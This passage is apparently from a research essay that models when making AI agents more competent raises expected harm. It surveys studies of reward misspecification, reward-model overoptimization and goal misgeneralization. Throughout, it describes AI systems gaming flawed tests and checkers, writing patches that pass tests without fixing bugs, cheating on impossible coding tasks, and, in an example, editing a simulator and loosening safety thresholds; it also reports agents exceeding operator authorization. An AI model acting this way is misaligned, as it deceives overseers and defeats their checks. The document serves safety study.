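Suppose the agent's goal-failure rate is 10%, and the team's training raises c from 0.6 to 0.9. Out of 100 attempts on unfamiliar code, the old agent produces 40 breakdowns, 54 real repairs and 6 misleading patches. The new one produces 10 breakdowns, 81 real repairs and 9 misleading patches. The company saves 30 from fewer breakdowns and gains 54 from the extra repairs, but loses 150 from the 3 extra misleading patches, so expected loss per attempt rises from 2.32 to 2.98.

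If the goal-failure rate were 2%, the same training would lower expected loss per attempt from −0.18 to −0.76. Over 100 attempts, it would produce only 0.6 more misleading patches, which would add 30 to the total loss. Fewer breakdowns would reduce the loss by 30, and additional repairs would reduce it by about 59.

The value of M matters most and is the hardest to estimate. With M = 10 the break-even rate would be 25%, and with M = 500 it would be about 0.6%. If misdirection does no more harm than a breakdown, the break-even rate is 100% and added competence can never hurt. This was true of CoinRun but not of the sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues. More harmful breakdowns, which a later section discusses, also raise the break-even rate.

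### What a matching gain has to match

People who worry about competent misdirection often say that gains in capability robustness need matching gains in goal robustness. The formula gives this a definite meaning, which is easier to see when the expected loss is written as

L = B + c(M + V)(m − m*).

To keep expected loss from rising, c × (m − m*) must not rise. If training raises c by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the amount by which the goal-failure rate exceeds the break-even rate has to fall by a third. At a 10% goal-failure rate, that excess is about 4.2 points and has to fall to 2.8, which means cutting the rate to 8.6%. Training that removes three-quarters of the breakdowns therefore has to remove only about one-seventh of the goal failures to offset the harm.

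| Goal-failure rate | Expected loss at c = 0.6 | Expected loss at c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.18 | −0.76 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 5.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8.6% | 1.88 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 2.32 | 2.98 |

A matching gain of this kind only keeps the project from making matters worse. At a goal-failure rate of 8.6% and c = 0.9, the company still loses 2.32 per attempt and would do better to switch the agent off. If the rate stays at 5%, training reduces the loss, but even an agent that never broke down would lose 0.6 per attempt. A perfectly competent agent is worth using only if its goal-failure rate is below V/(M + V), which is 3.8% here. Between 3.8% and 5.8%, added competence reduces the loss, but the company would still do better not to use the agent.

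When the goal-failure rate is below break-even, a gain in competence helps even without a matching reduction in goal failures. Reducing goal failures helps at any goal-failure rate, as long as the system is sometimes competent, and it helps more when the system is more competent. Cutting the rate by one percentage point saves about 0.31 per attempt at c = 0.6 and 0.47 at c = 0.9.

Better checking could also provide the matching gain. If reviewers caught half of the misleading patches, and each catch caused only the same small loss as rejecting a broken patch, the average loss from misdirection would fall from 50 to 25.5 and the break-even goal-failure rate would rise to 10.9%. Making the agent with a 10% goal-failure rate more competent would then do slightly more good than harm.

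Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar for their robot. If a person regularly updates the proxy to count the attributes that matter most at the margin, each round of optimization improves the world. This holds only while the robot wastes no resources, the person can still change the proxy, and the robot moves slowly enough for the person to react before the current proxy stops working. A robot that optimizes faster needs faster correction, so increasing its speed alone could make a safe arrangement unsafe.

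### Estimating the losses

The formula measures B, M and V from a zero point at which nobody uses the system. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar reference point, *baseline value*, which is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. They call anything below it detrimental. That includes a robot knocking over a vase, so they distinguish accidents from catastrophes with a second reference point, *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. They argue that orthogonal value is typically far below the baseline because people have spent a long time making the world suit them. They measure how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value, which is roughly how much of people's past work the agent undoes.

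Orthogonal value gives a rough idea of how large M could get for a powerful system. The worst possible outcome would overstate the loss, because it would require an agent deliberately trying to do harm, and an agent pursuing an unrelated goal does damage only as a side effect. The loss from a tidy patch that leaves a bug in place is much closer to the loss from the broken vase.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when competence leads to catastrophe, using an example close to the maintenance agent. In it, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acts at random would probably cause small hiccups at worst, because it takes skill even to write a change that reviewers accept. A highly capable agent, rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests, could loosen the safety thresholds that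 trigger protective shutdowns and edit the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would put the grid at risk of a serious blackout. In the formula, B is small and M is enormous, so the break-even rate is close to zero.

M can also grow as systems become more capable, although it is fixed in the formula. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests measuring expected harm as the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by a harm size that grows over time. If the harm per instance doubled every year, the rate would have to halve every year just to keep expected harm constant, and a benchmark that reports only the rate would show steady progress. In the maintenance example, doubling M from 50 to 100 lowers the break-even rate from 5.8% to 2.9%.

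### When the goal-failure rate changes with competence

The formula also assumes that the goal-failure rate stays the same as competence rises, but the planner's rate changed. The planner always chose the harmless plan below 84% accuracy and the harmful one above it, so in effect m jumped from 0 to 1.

If m can change, the reviewer needs to know what happens to the attempts that used to break down. Added competence does harm when the share of these rescued attempts that end in misdirection is above the break-even rate, assuming the other attempts turn out as before. The average rate across all attempts can be misleading. Suppose the old agent's goal-failure rate was only 2%, but 20% of the rescued attempts become misleading patches. The overall rate rises to 8%, and expected loss rises from −0.18 to 2.04. A team relying on the old 2% rate would have expected a clear benefit.

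This could easily happen with the maintenance agent. It breaks down mostly in the most unfamiliar code, which in the company's old system also has the weakest tests. That is where a patch is most likely to pass the tests without fixing the bug. The team can check by running the new agent on the tasks where the old one broke down and counting how many of its patches actually fix the bug.

Ngo and colleagues give a reason to expect more goal failures as competence grows. Suppose a system has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from people's. The more strategies it can find for making money, the more likely it is to find one that is honest only by its own standard. A less capable system with the same goals might never find one.

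Training a system against a flawed reward model amplifies the flaws. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted mixture of what people really find acceptable and a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the training data. Tuning a model on this reward makes high-scoring outputs exponentially more likely, so it promotes the spurious feature along with acceptability. In an example with two possible outputs, tuning lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

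Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its reward function contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. The reward function has to identify a very large number of safe outcomes, because nobody knows in advance which will be attainable. The theorem assumes that the agent perfectly optimizes its proxy reward and that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, except perhaps a group of similar ones. Human preferences are probably more predictable than that. Marklund and colleagues discuss generalization only in a simplified form and leave other forms for future work.

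They also prove "Goldilocks' Law", which says that some limited amount of capability can be better than either extreme. However little information a designer can supply, some proxy and some level of constraint will make the agent do better than an uninformed one, provided that uninformed policies are not all equally good. The loss formula cannot produce this result with a fixed m, because expected loss is then a straight line in c and the best amount of competence is always none or as much as possible. The planner, whose goal-failure rate did change, did best just below 84% accuracy.

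The evidence from language models is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models from the same families on tasks that pressured them to meet a performance target. In some cases the smaller model behaved safely and the larger one did not, but in the Qwen3.6 family the much larger model was markedly safer than the one with 27 billion parameters. The paper suggests that greater capability can help a model find ways to game a target, but can also help it see where an unsafe shortcut would lead and report honestly that it missed the target. It concludes that increasing scale does not consistently make models more or less safe. This explanation is plausible, though the comparison assumes that models in the same family had the same kind of training.

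*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents for misaligned actions, found that the link between how deeply a model reasons and how often it misbehaves also varies by model. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of cases when it had both a motive and an opportunity, but laid out full strategic reasoning in only 30% of its responses. A team could not safely assume that training its agent to reason more carefully would make goal failures either rarer or more common. Pan and colleagues found that, among simpler agents, the more capable ones diverged further from the intended goal when their reward was wrong (see the next section).

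### Competence leads to wider use

The formula gives the loss per attempt, so it leaves out how often people use the system. Companies tend to use a system more when it is more reliable. If the maintenance agent's goal-failure rate stays at 10% and the company assigns it 1,000 tasks instead of 100 because it has improved, the total loss rises from 232 to 2,980. Most of that increase comes from the extra tasks.

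Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, notes that learning the wrong goal often makes a system fail at its task too. For example, a system trained to detect skin cancer may learn that tumours photographed next to a ruler are malignant, and it will then do badly on more varied images. She argues that systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to be deployed, to the extent that goal failures come with capability failures. Her claim is limited to those cases, but similar reasoning applies to systems that are simply unreliable, since a company is unlikely to keep using a maintenance agent that breaks down on most tasks.

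If unreliability keeps a system out of use, its actual loss is zero, whatever the formula gives. A robustness project that leads a company to start using the system therefore has to produce a net benefit, not just a smaller loss. At a goal-failure rate of 5%, raising c from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the loss per attempt from 0.76 to 0.64 if the company would have used the agent anyway. If the company would use it only at 0.9, the project causes a loss of 0.64 per attempt where there was none. In that case, the goal-failure rate has to be below about 3.6% for the project to do good.

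Wider use multiplies benefits too, so at a rate of 2% it would be a good reason to fund the project. Testing also keeps some competent systems with wrong goals out of use. Hadshar points out that a misspecified goal can cause large-scale harm only if it is subtle enough that people still deploy the system in high-stakes settings, but diverges sharply from the intended goal there. The maintenance agent's one-input patches are subtle enough to pass a company's checks.

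Wider use can outweigh better alignment. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview described it as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but also as much more capable than its predecessors and used with more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that the model also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who might put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would because clients are more likely to follow a guide they trust onto a difficult climb. This is a developer's judgement about its own model, not a measurement of how often the model fails. But in the formula, a fall in m from 4% to 2% would not offset a fourfold rise in M, even without any extra use.

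### Revealing a goal failure or creating one

In the planner example, the reward model overrated plan B no matter how accurate the transition model was. At 80% accuracy, the planner avoided plan B only because it predicted that it would fail to carry it out. Improving the transition model therefore exposed an error that was already there.

A team that improves a planner could defend its project by arguing that the fault belongs to whoever trained the reward model. That may be right about who made the mistake, but the faulty scores did no harm until the planner was accurate enough to act on them. Someone deciding whether to deploy the improved planner should therefore consider how it changes the expected loss, whichever component is to blame.

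Whether the failure first appears in testing or in use matters more. Customers suffer the consequences if it first appears in use, but testing lets developers learn something that they could not easily have learned from a weaker system. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a goal failure in each trial where it stays competent. If it stays competent in 20 of 100 trials, there is about a 12% chance that testers will see no goal failures. If it stays competent in 60, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Making an agent more competent in a sandbox, on tasks where the proxy and the goal diverge, can therefore be useful safety work even if the agent turns out to be too dangerous to release.

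For the same reason, the lack of known failures is less reassuring. All the examples of goal failure that Hadshar found were demonstrations, and she found no evidence of real-world harm from them. One possible explanation, she thought, was that systems at the time were not goal-directed enough, or could not reason abstractly enough, to fail in the more worrying ways. A researcher she interviewed gave the example of an AI that decides to take over the world to fetch a coffee. No system at the time could reason at the level where that mistake occurs, so nobody could have observed it. The absence of such failures in weaker systems is therefore poor evidence about stronger ones, though it is not evidence that stronger systems will have them.

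Training for competence can also create a goal failure. If the maintenance team gives the agent credit for recovering from a tool error whenever the tests pass afterwards, the training rewards passing tests as well as teaching persistence. The agent could become more inclined to treat the tests as its target.

To find out which has happened, the team could remove the obstacles that used to stop the old agent, by installing the missing packages and lifting the time limits, and then run it on the same unfamiliar code as the new agent. If the old agent now writes one-input patches as often as the new one, it already had the wrong goal, and any other project that made it more reliable would have exposed the problem too. If it writes far fewer, the new training probably taught the agent to aim to pass the tests, and the team should change what that training rewards.

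## What happened when agents were made more capable

The planner example and the loss formula show how added competence could do harm. To find out whether it does, a researcher can leave a flaw in an agent's goal, make the agent more capable, and measure the outcome that people care about. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2021 and 2022 and used small game-playing agents, simulators, and language models far weaker than today's. Newer studies repeat parts of them with current models, and the results only partly agree.

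### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, restrictions during a COVID epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each setting they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies for it, making nine proxies in all. They trained each agent on a proxy alone and then measured both rewards. To make the agents more capable, they mainly enlarged the neural networks, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

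| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | – |
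| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the second traffic case with an abrupt fall, the agent controlled a car that had to join a busy highway. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped car never arrived. As with the planner that switched to plan B, the outcome changed abruptly when the larger networks adopted a strategy the smaller ones had not used.

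Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions, and concluded that extrapolating from weaker agents is not enough to predict them. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Each detector had at least one task on which it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

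The four harmless cases matter as much for a reviewer. A flawed proxy does no damage when the best way to maximize it also raises the true reward. In one case, the proxy rewarded an agent playing Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, lived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

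Some of the harmful cases are also mild. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. This counts as worse only because the true reward included the political cost of restricting people before they could see a reason for it. In the insulin simulation, the larger network lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used so much insulin that treatment cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance might prefer that. The loss formula's cost of misdirection is small in both cases, and some people would not count either as a loss.

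The researchers also varied three capabilities other than network size, each in a single setting. In Riverraid, where the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training at first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The same proxy had done no harm as networks grew, so whether a proxy does harm can depend on which capability increases. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More random testing for COVID, which gave the agent a better picture of infections, lowered the true reward slightly. The last two changes resemble ordinary robustness projects, which improve perception and control, but a single setting for each is weak evidence.

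Pan and colleagues compared the proxy reward with the true reward across the states their agents visited and found a negative correlation in only one traffic case. In most of the others the two rewards correlated strongly, yet the true reward could still fall. A reviewer therefore learns little from seeing that a proxy tracks the real goal in ordinary use.

### Pushing harder against the same flawed score

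Developers commonly optimize a language model against a reward model either by training it with reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as optimization by either method increases.

Human judgements are expensive, so researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained to imitate its preferences. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score, which rose, peaked and then fell.

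They measured how far the answers had moved by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score under best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the imitator's errors pull it back. The score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the gain is gone, and further optimization gives worse answers than the untouched model. The formula was proposed from data up to n = 1,000 and then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls. Larger imitators had a smaller β, so a better imitator delays the decline.

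More human feedback also delays the point at which true reward starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats that point as a function of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A developer with few comparisons would have to stop optimizing sooner.

Newer experiments show the same decline, sometimes a steep one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning against an automatic checker that passed some wrong answers. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong answers that passed the checker replaced most of the correct answers and nearly all of the rejected ones, which had been the visible failures. The pattern held in all five repetitions. But the starting model already got many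 wrong answers past the checker, so the experiment shows an existing flaw growing rather than a new one arising.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests robots with both a perfect and a faulty verifier, a control that most of this work lacks. The robot's model proposes N actions and the verifier picks one. With a perfect verifier, a larger N raised the rate at which the robot completed its task safely from 43.8% to 49.8%, and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With a faulty verifier, a larger N could make the robot perform worse. In one group of tasks that involved human safety, raising N from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. When the task was to hand over a soda, completion fell from 50% to 10% as N went from 5 to 75, though with no violations. These examples were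 picked because the effect was strong in them, so they do not show its usual size. The comparison still shows that more search can hurt when the verifier's scores are wrong, even though it helped when they were right.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Training reliably raised the visible reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

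### Larger models against the same flawed score

Optimizing for longer and using a larger model are different ways to add capability, and the second has a less consistent effect.

Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion when both were optimized against the same reward model, though they had expected the larger model to exploit it sooner. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the start as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues suggested that a larger model might imitate the human examples in its earlier training more accurately without searching harder for high scores.

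They tested only two sizes, and they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. More recently, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. A weaker language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria and awarded credit. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which a model had just started to earn credit, and counted how many of them three stronger judges unanimously rejected. This is close to what the loss formula needs, the share of newly rescued attempts that end in misdirection.

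That share began near 39% for all three models and rose by about 25 percentage points over training. The larger models earned higher scores from the stronger judges, so they were better at the task but no more or less prone to exploit the checker. The quality of the checker made a bigger difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. The judges were language models, but they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with one another in published comparisons.

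In another experiment, larger models exploited flawed rewards less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of one model to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of an answer and strongly favoured refusing. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model judged how often the trained models' outputs exploited the reward, and whether they were worse than the same models' outputs before reinforcement learning.

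| Parameters | Exploiting outputs, first reward | Exploiting outputs, second reward | Outputs worse than before, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Larger models did better under both rewards, but training on the worse reward still made the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse in 54.9% of cases. The average change was positive for the 2-billion-parameter model trained on the better reward and negative for the 32-billion-parameter model trained on the worse one.

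Whether larger models did better or worse depended on the training method. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. With the DAPO method, exploitation fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, it stayed at 67–68%, and the share of harmless questions that the model handled worse than before rose from 79.5% to 86.1%. All of these results come from one family of models.

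*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding tasks with a flawed reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model exploited the flaw at a rate of 0.08, while three families of base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so at rates of 0.45 to 0.50. On a measure of how well each model could predict what the flawed evaluator would accept, the smallest model scored 0.10 and the larger ones 0.60 to 0.65. This suggests that a model has to understand the evaluator before it can exploit it.

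The two trends are compatible if the exploits differ in difficulty. Any model can refuse a question, so a small model can exploit a reward for refusing, while a larger one may have enough skill to do well without the exploit. Writing code that passes a flawed test without solving the problem takes some skill, and below that level the flaw stays hidden, as plan B did in the planner example. This is a conjecture, since neither study varied the difficulty of the exploit.

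Another result bears on Mikulik's worry about coherent pursuit of a wrong objective. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models with a built-in tendency to exploit rewards and trained them to be more consistent. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, this reduced the tendency in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters it did so in none, and the tendency grew by 23% on average. The study's proposed explanation is that larger models carry out such strategies more coherently, so the extra training stabilizes them. The 70-billion-parameter result rests on ten runs for each built-in flaw.

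### When the reward is correct

In nearly all of these experiments the reward was flawed, but the CoinRun agent had a correct one. This difference affects how much a reviewer can infer about one case from the other.

The effect of skill on a target that is already wrong carries over, because once an agent pursues the wrong thing in a new situation, the damage depends on what it pursues and how well, whatever caused the mistake. The robot experiment is the best guide to this effect because extra search did not change the scores.

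Under a flawed reward, each additional step of training can reinforce exploiting the flaw, because doing so earns reward. Under a correct reward, pursuing a proxy earns nothing extra. More training then pushes the agent towards the goal in situations where the proxy and the goal diverge, but leaves its choice between them open where they coincide. So the harm that Pan and colleagues saw from longer training in Riverraid is not evidence that longer training makes goal failures worse when the reward is correct. Developers can also spot a wrong goal more easily under a correct reward, because the agent earns less reward as soon as they test it in a situation where the proxy and the goal diverge.

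Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. Randomizing the coin's position in only 2% of levels made goal failures much rarer, and a larger share reduced them further.

Capability failures seem to have risen as goal failures fell. The researchers graphed the rates without discussing this, but a commenter on an earlier write-up, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read from the graph that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels had cut goal failures to about a third, while agents died or got stuck more often. The commenter guessed that these agents had learned that they had to do something harder than run right but were not yet good at it. That would fit the 2-D picture of robustness, with a gain in goal robustness and a smaller loss in capability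 robustness. The 2022 paper counts goal failures on levels with random coins and capability failures on training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, so the two rates should not be added together.

If the commenter's reading is right, the change would help a team whose agent's goal-failure rate is above break-even, because fewer competent attempts and fewer wrong ones would both lower its losses. The change is less favourable in CoinRun, where a wrong run to the end is no worse than a death, so extra deaths count fully against the gain.

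Training on a few levels that reveal the intended goal is not always enough to teach it. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then with it placed randomly in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still works fairly well when the cheese is near it, so these levels gave a weaker signal about the goal than a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level.

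*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* adds a check that such agents have kept their skill. In its version of the maze, the researchers counted how often the mouse reached the corner, a score they never used in training. Agents that did badly at finding the cheese still often reached the corner, so they failed because they had the wrong goal, not because they got lost.

These studies changed what the agents trained on but kept their capability roughly the same. So did *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a much larger study. It compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to test whether the sequence of training stages predicts the goal an agent pursues. There is much less direct evidence about what happens when an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward becomes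 more capable. The sphere-visiting agent that followed the anti-expert is one of the clearest cases, but it is a single comparison in a toy world.

### Comparing released models

Several benchmarks compare released language models, which span a much wider range of capability. These models also differ in how their developers trained them to behave, so the comparisons cannot keep a goal flaw the same while capability varies.

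*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54.0% of one set of tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a similar test, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found no cheating in 240 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, although it never endorsed a shortcut in response to 200 written dilemmas. All three models are recent and capable, so the difference probably comes from training rather than capability.

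On tasks that a model can solve honestly, stronger models tend to cheat less. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tests and found a smaller gap for stronger models, though the gap was never zero. Weak and strong models both scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that cheating generally fell as models solved more problems, with exceptions such as o4-mini and GPT-5 on ambiguous tasks.

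Task difficulty may explain much of this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models and found that most of them cheated more as tasks got harder. A model that can do the work has less need for a shortcut, so a stronger model will cheat less on a fixed set of tasks. It may start to cheat again on harder ones, a possibility *EvilGenie* could not rule out. For the maintenance agent, a lower rate of misleading patches on last year's bugs is therefore weak evidence about how the more capable agent will behave on the unfamiliar code it will now attempt.

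The evidence from 2026 supports a narrower claim than the one Pan and colleagues drew from their simulators, where more capable agents tended to exploit flawed rewards more. Further optimization against a score that stays flawed still tends to lower true quality eventually, in both language models and robots. But larger models exploit the same flaw more in some experiments, equally in others and less in others, and the quality of the score has often mattered more than the size of the model. No general rule applies, so a reviewer needs the particular system's goal-failure rate before and after the change.

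In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that agents working on long tasks had gone beyond what their operators authorized. The report does not isolate capability as the cause, because longer tasks also give agents more opportunities to exceed their authorization, and newer models differ from older ones in training as well as capability.

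## What remains when language models' random errors are removed

In the highway experiment, the larger networks stopped the car on the ramp because stopping scored well. Language models often fail less predictably. A model asked the same hard question three times may give two different wrong answers and then the right one. If most of a model's errors are like this, making it more reliable should remove most of its failures, leaving the errors it makes every time.

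### The hot mess theory

In an essay, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal relentlessly. He thought people were evidence against this, since they are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and yet constantly change their aims and undermine their own plans.

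He tested the idea on 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, without telling them his hypothesis. Four of them drew up a list of 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well one fixed goal could explain the entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

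This is weak evidence about AI. The raters agreed on intelligence but differed widely on coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the result suggestive. He also allowed that people may see clever behaviour as incoherent because they do not understand it. In a footnote he restated the theory as a measurable prediction that most of a very intelligent system's error will be variance and little of it bias.

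### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) made that measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Statisticians normally define bias and variance over many retrainings of a model, but here the researchers kept each model fixed and asked it the same question many times. *Bias* is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and *variance* is the part that changes.

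For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. Let f be the probabilities that the model gives the options on one attempt, and f̄ the average of f over all attempts. Then

average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f − f̄|².

The left side is the total error, the first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the sum of the variance over all questions divided by the sum of the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. Their main results use a related formula based on KL divergence, which gave similar patterns.

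The coding experiments used SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects, and recorded which unit tests each attempted fix passed. Suppose a test passes in 18 of 30 attempts. The error is 0.4, the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Variance makes up 60% of the error, and for any single test this share equals the pass rate. A high share of variance therefore means that most of the model's failures are on tests that it passes in other attempts. A test that it never passes contributes only bias.

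The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. Besides SWE-bench, they used GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and a set of safety questions about the models themselves, such as whether they would accept a change to their training objective. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters. The research dates from summer 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of these.

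### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

The clearest result is that, on every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or, in coding, took more actions. For the Qwen3 models on GPQA, this trend was almost identical at every size, although the larger models were more accurate. However, the researchers' plots for the multiple-choice safety questions leave out the question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

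Models reason for longer on harder questions, so length might only be a sign of difficulty. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. Accuracy differed little between the two halves, but errors in the longer half were much more variable. Telling the models to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

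A critique on the forum LessWrong offers another explanation for the split by median. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers whichever model was reasoning, and the result would reflect the questions more than the models. The experiment cannot rule this out. A model that is already unsure may also reason for longer and answer less consistently, which would explain why instructing models to reason for longer did not have the same effect. The correlation still holds, so an unusually long attempt is a reason to check the answer.

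### Larger models

Model size had a less uniform effect. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors on every group. On the easy questions, a larger share of their remaining errors were consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell with size about as fast as elsewhere but variance fell more slowly, so the share of variance stayed level or rose. The researchers call this last trend noisy. It also appeared in the Gemma3 models but not in Llama3 on MMLU.

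The abstract says that in several settings larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones. RobertM's February 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, called this a selective account of mixed results. In Gemma3, the share of error due to variance fell with size on four of the five groups of questions, and the rise in Qwen3 looked like noise to RobertM. RobertM first wrote that coherence rose with size in almost every experiment, but withdrew that claim after a commenter listed exceptions. Hägele and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's alignment blog now calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which fits their data better than the abstract's claim does.

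In a controlled experiment, they also trained small networks, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

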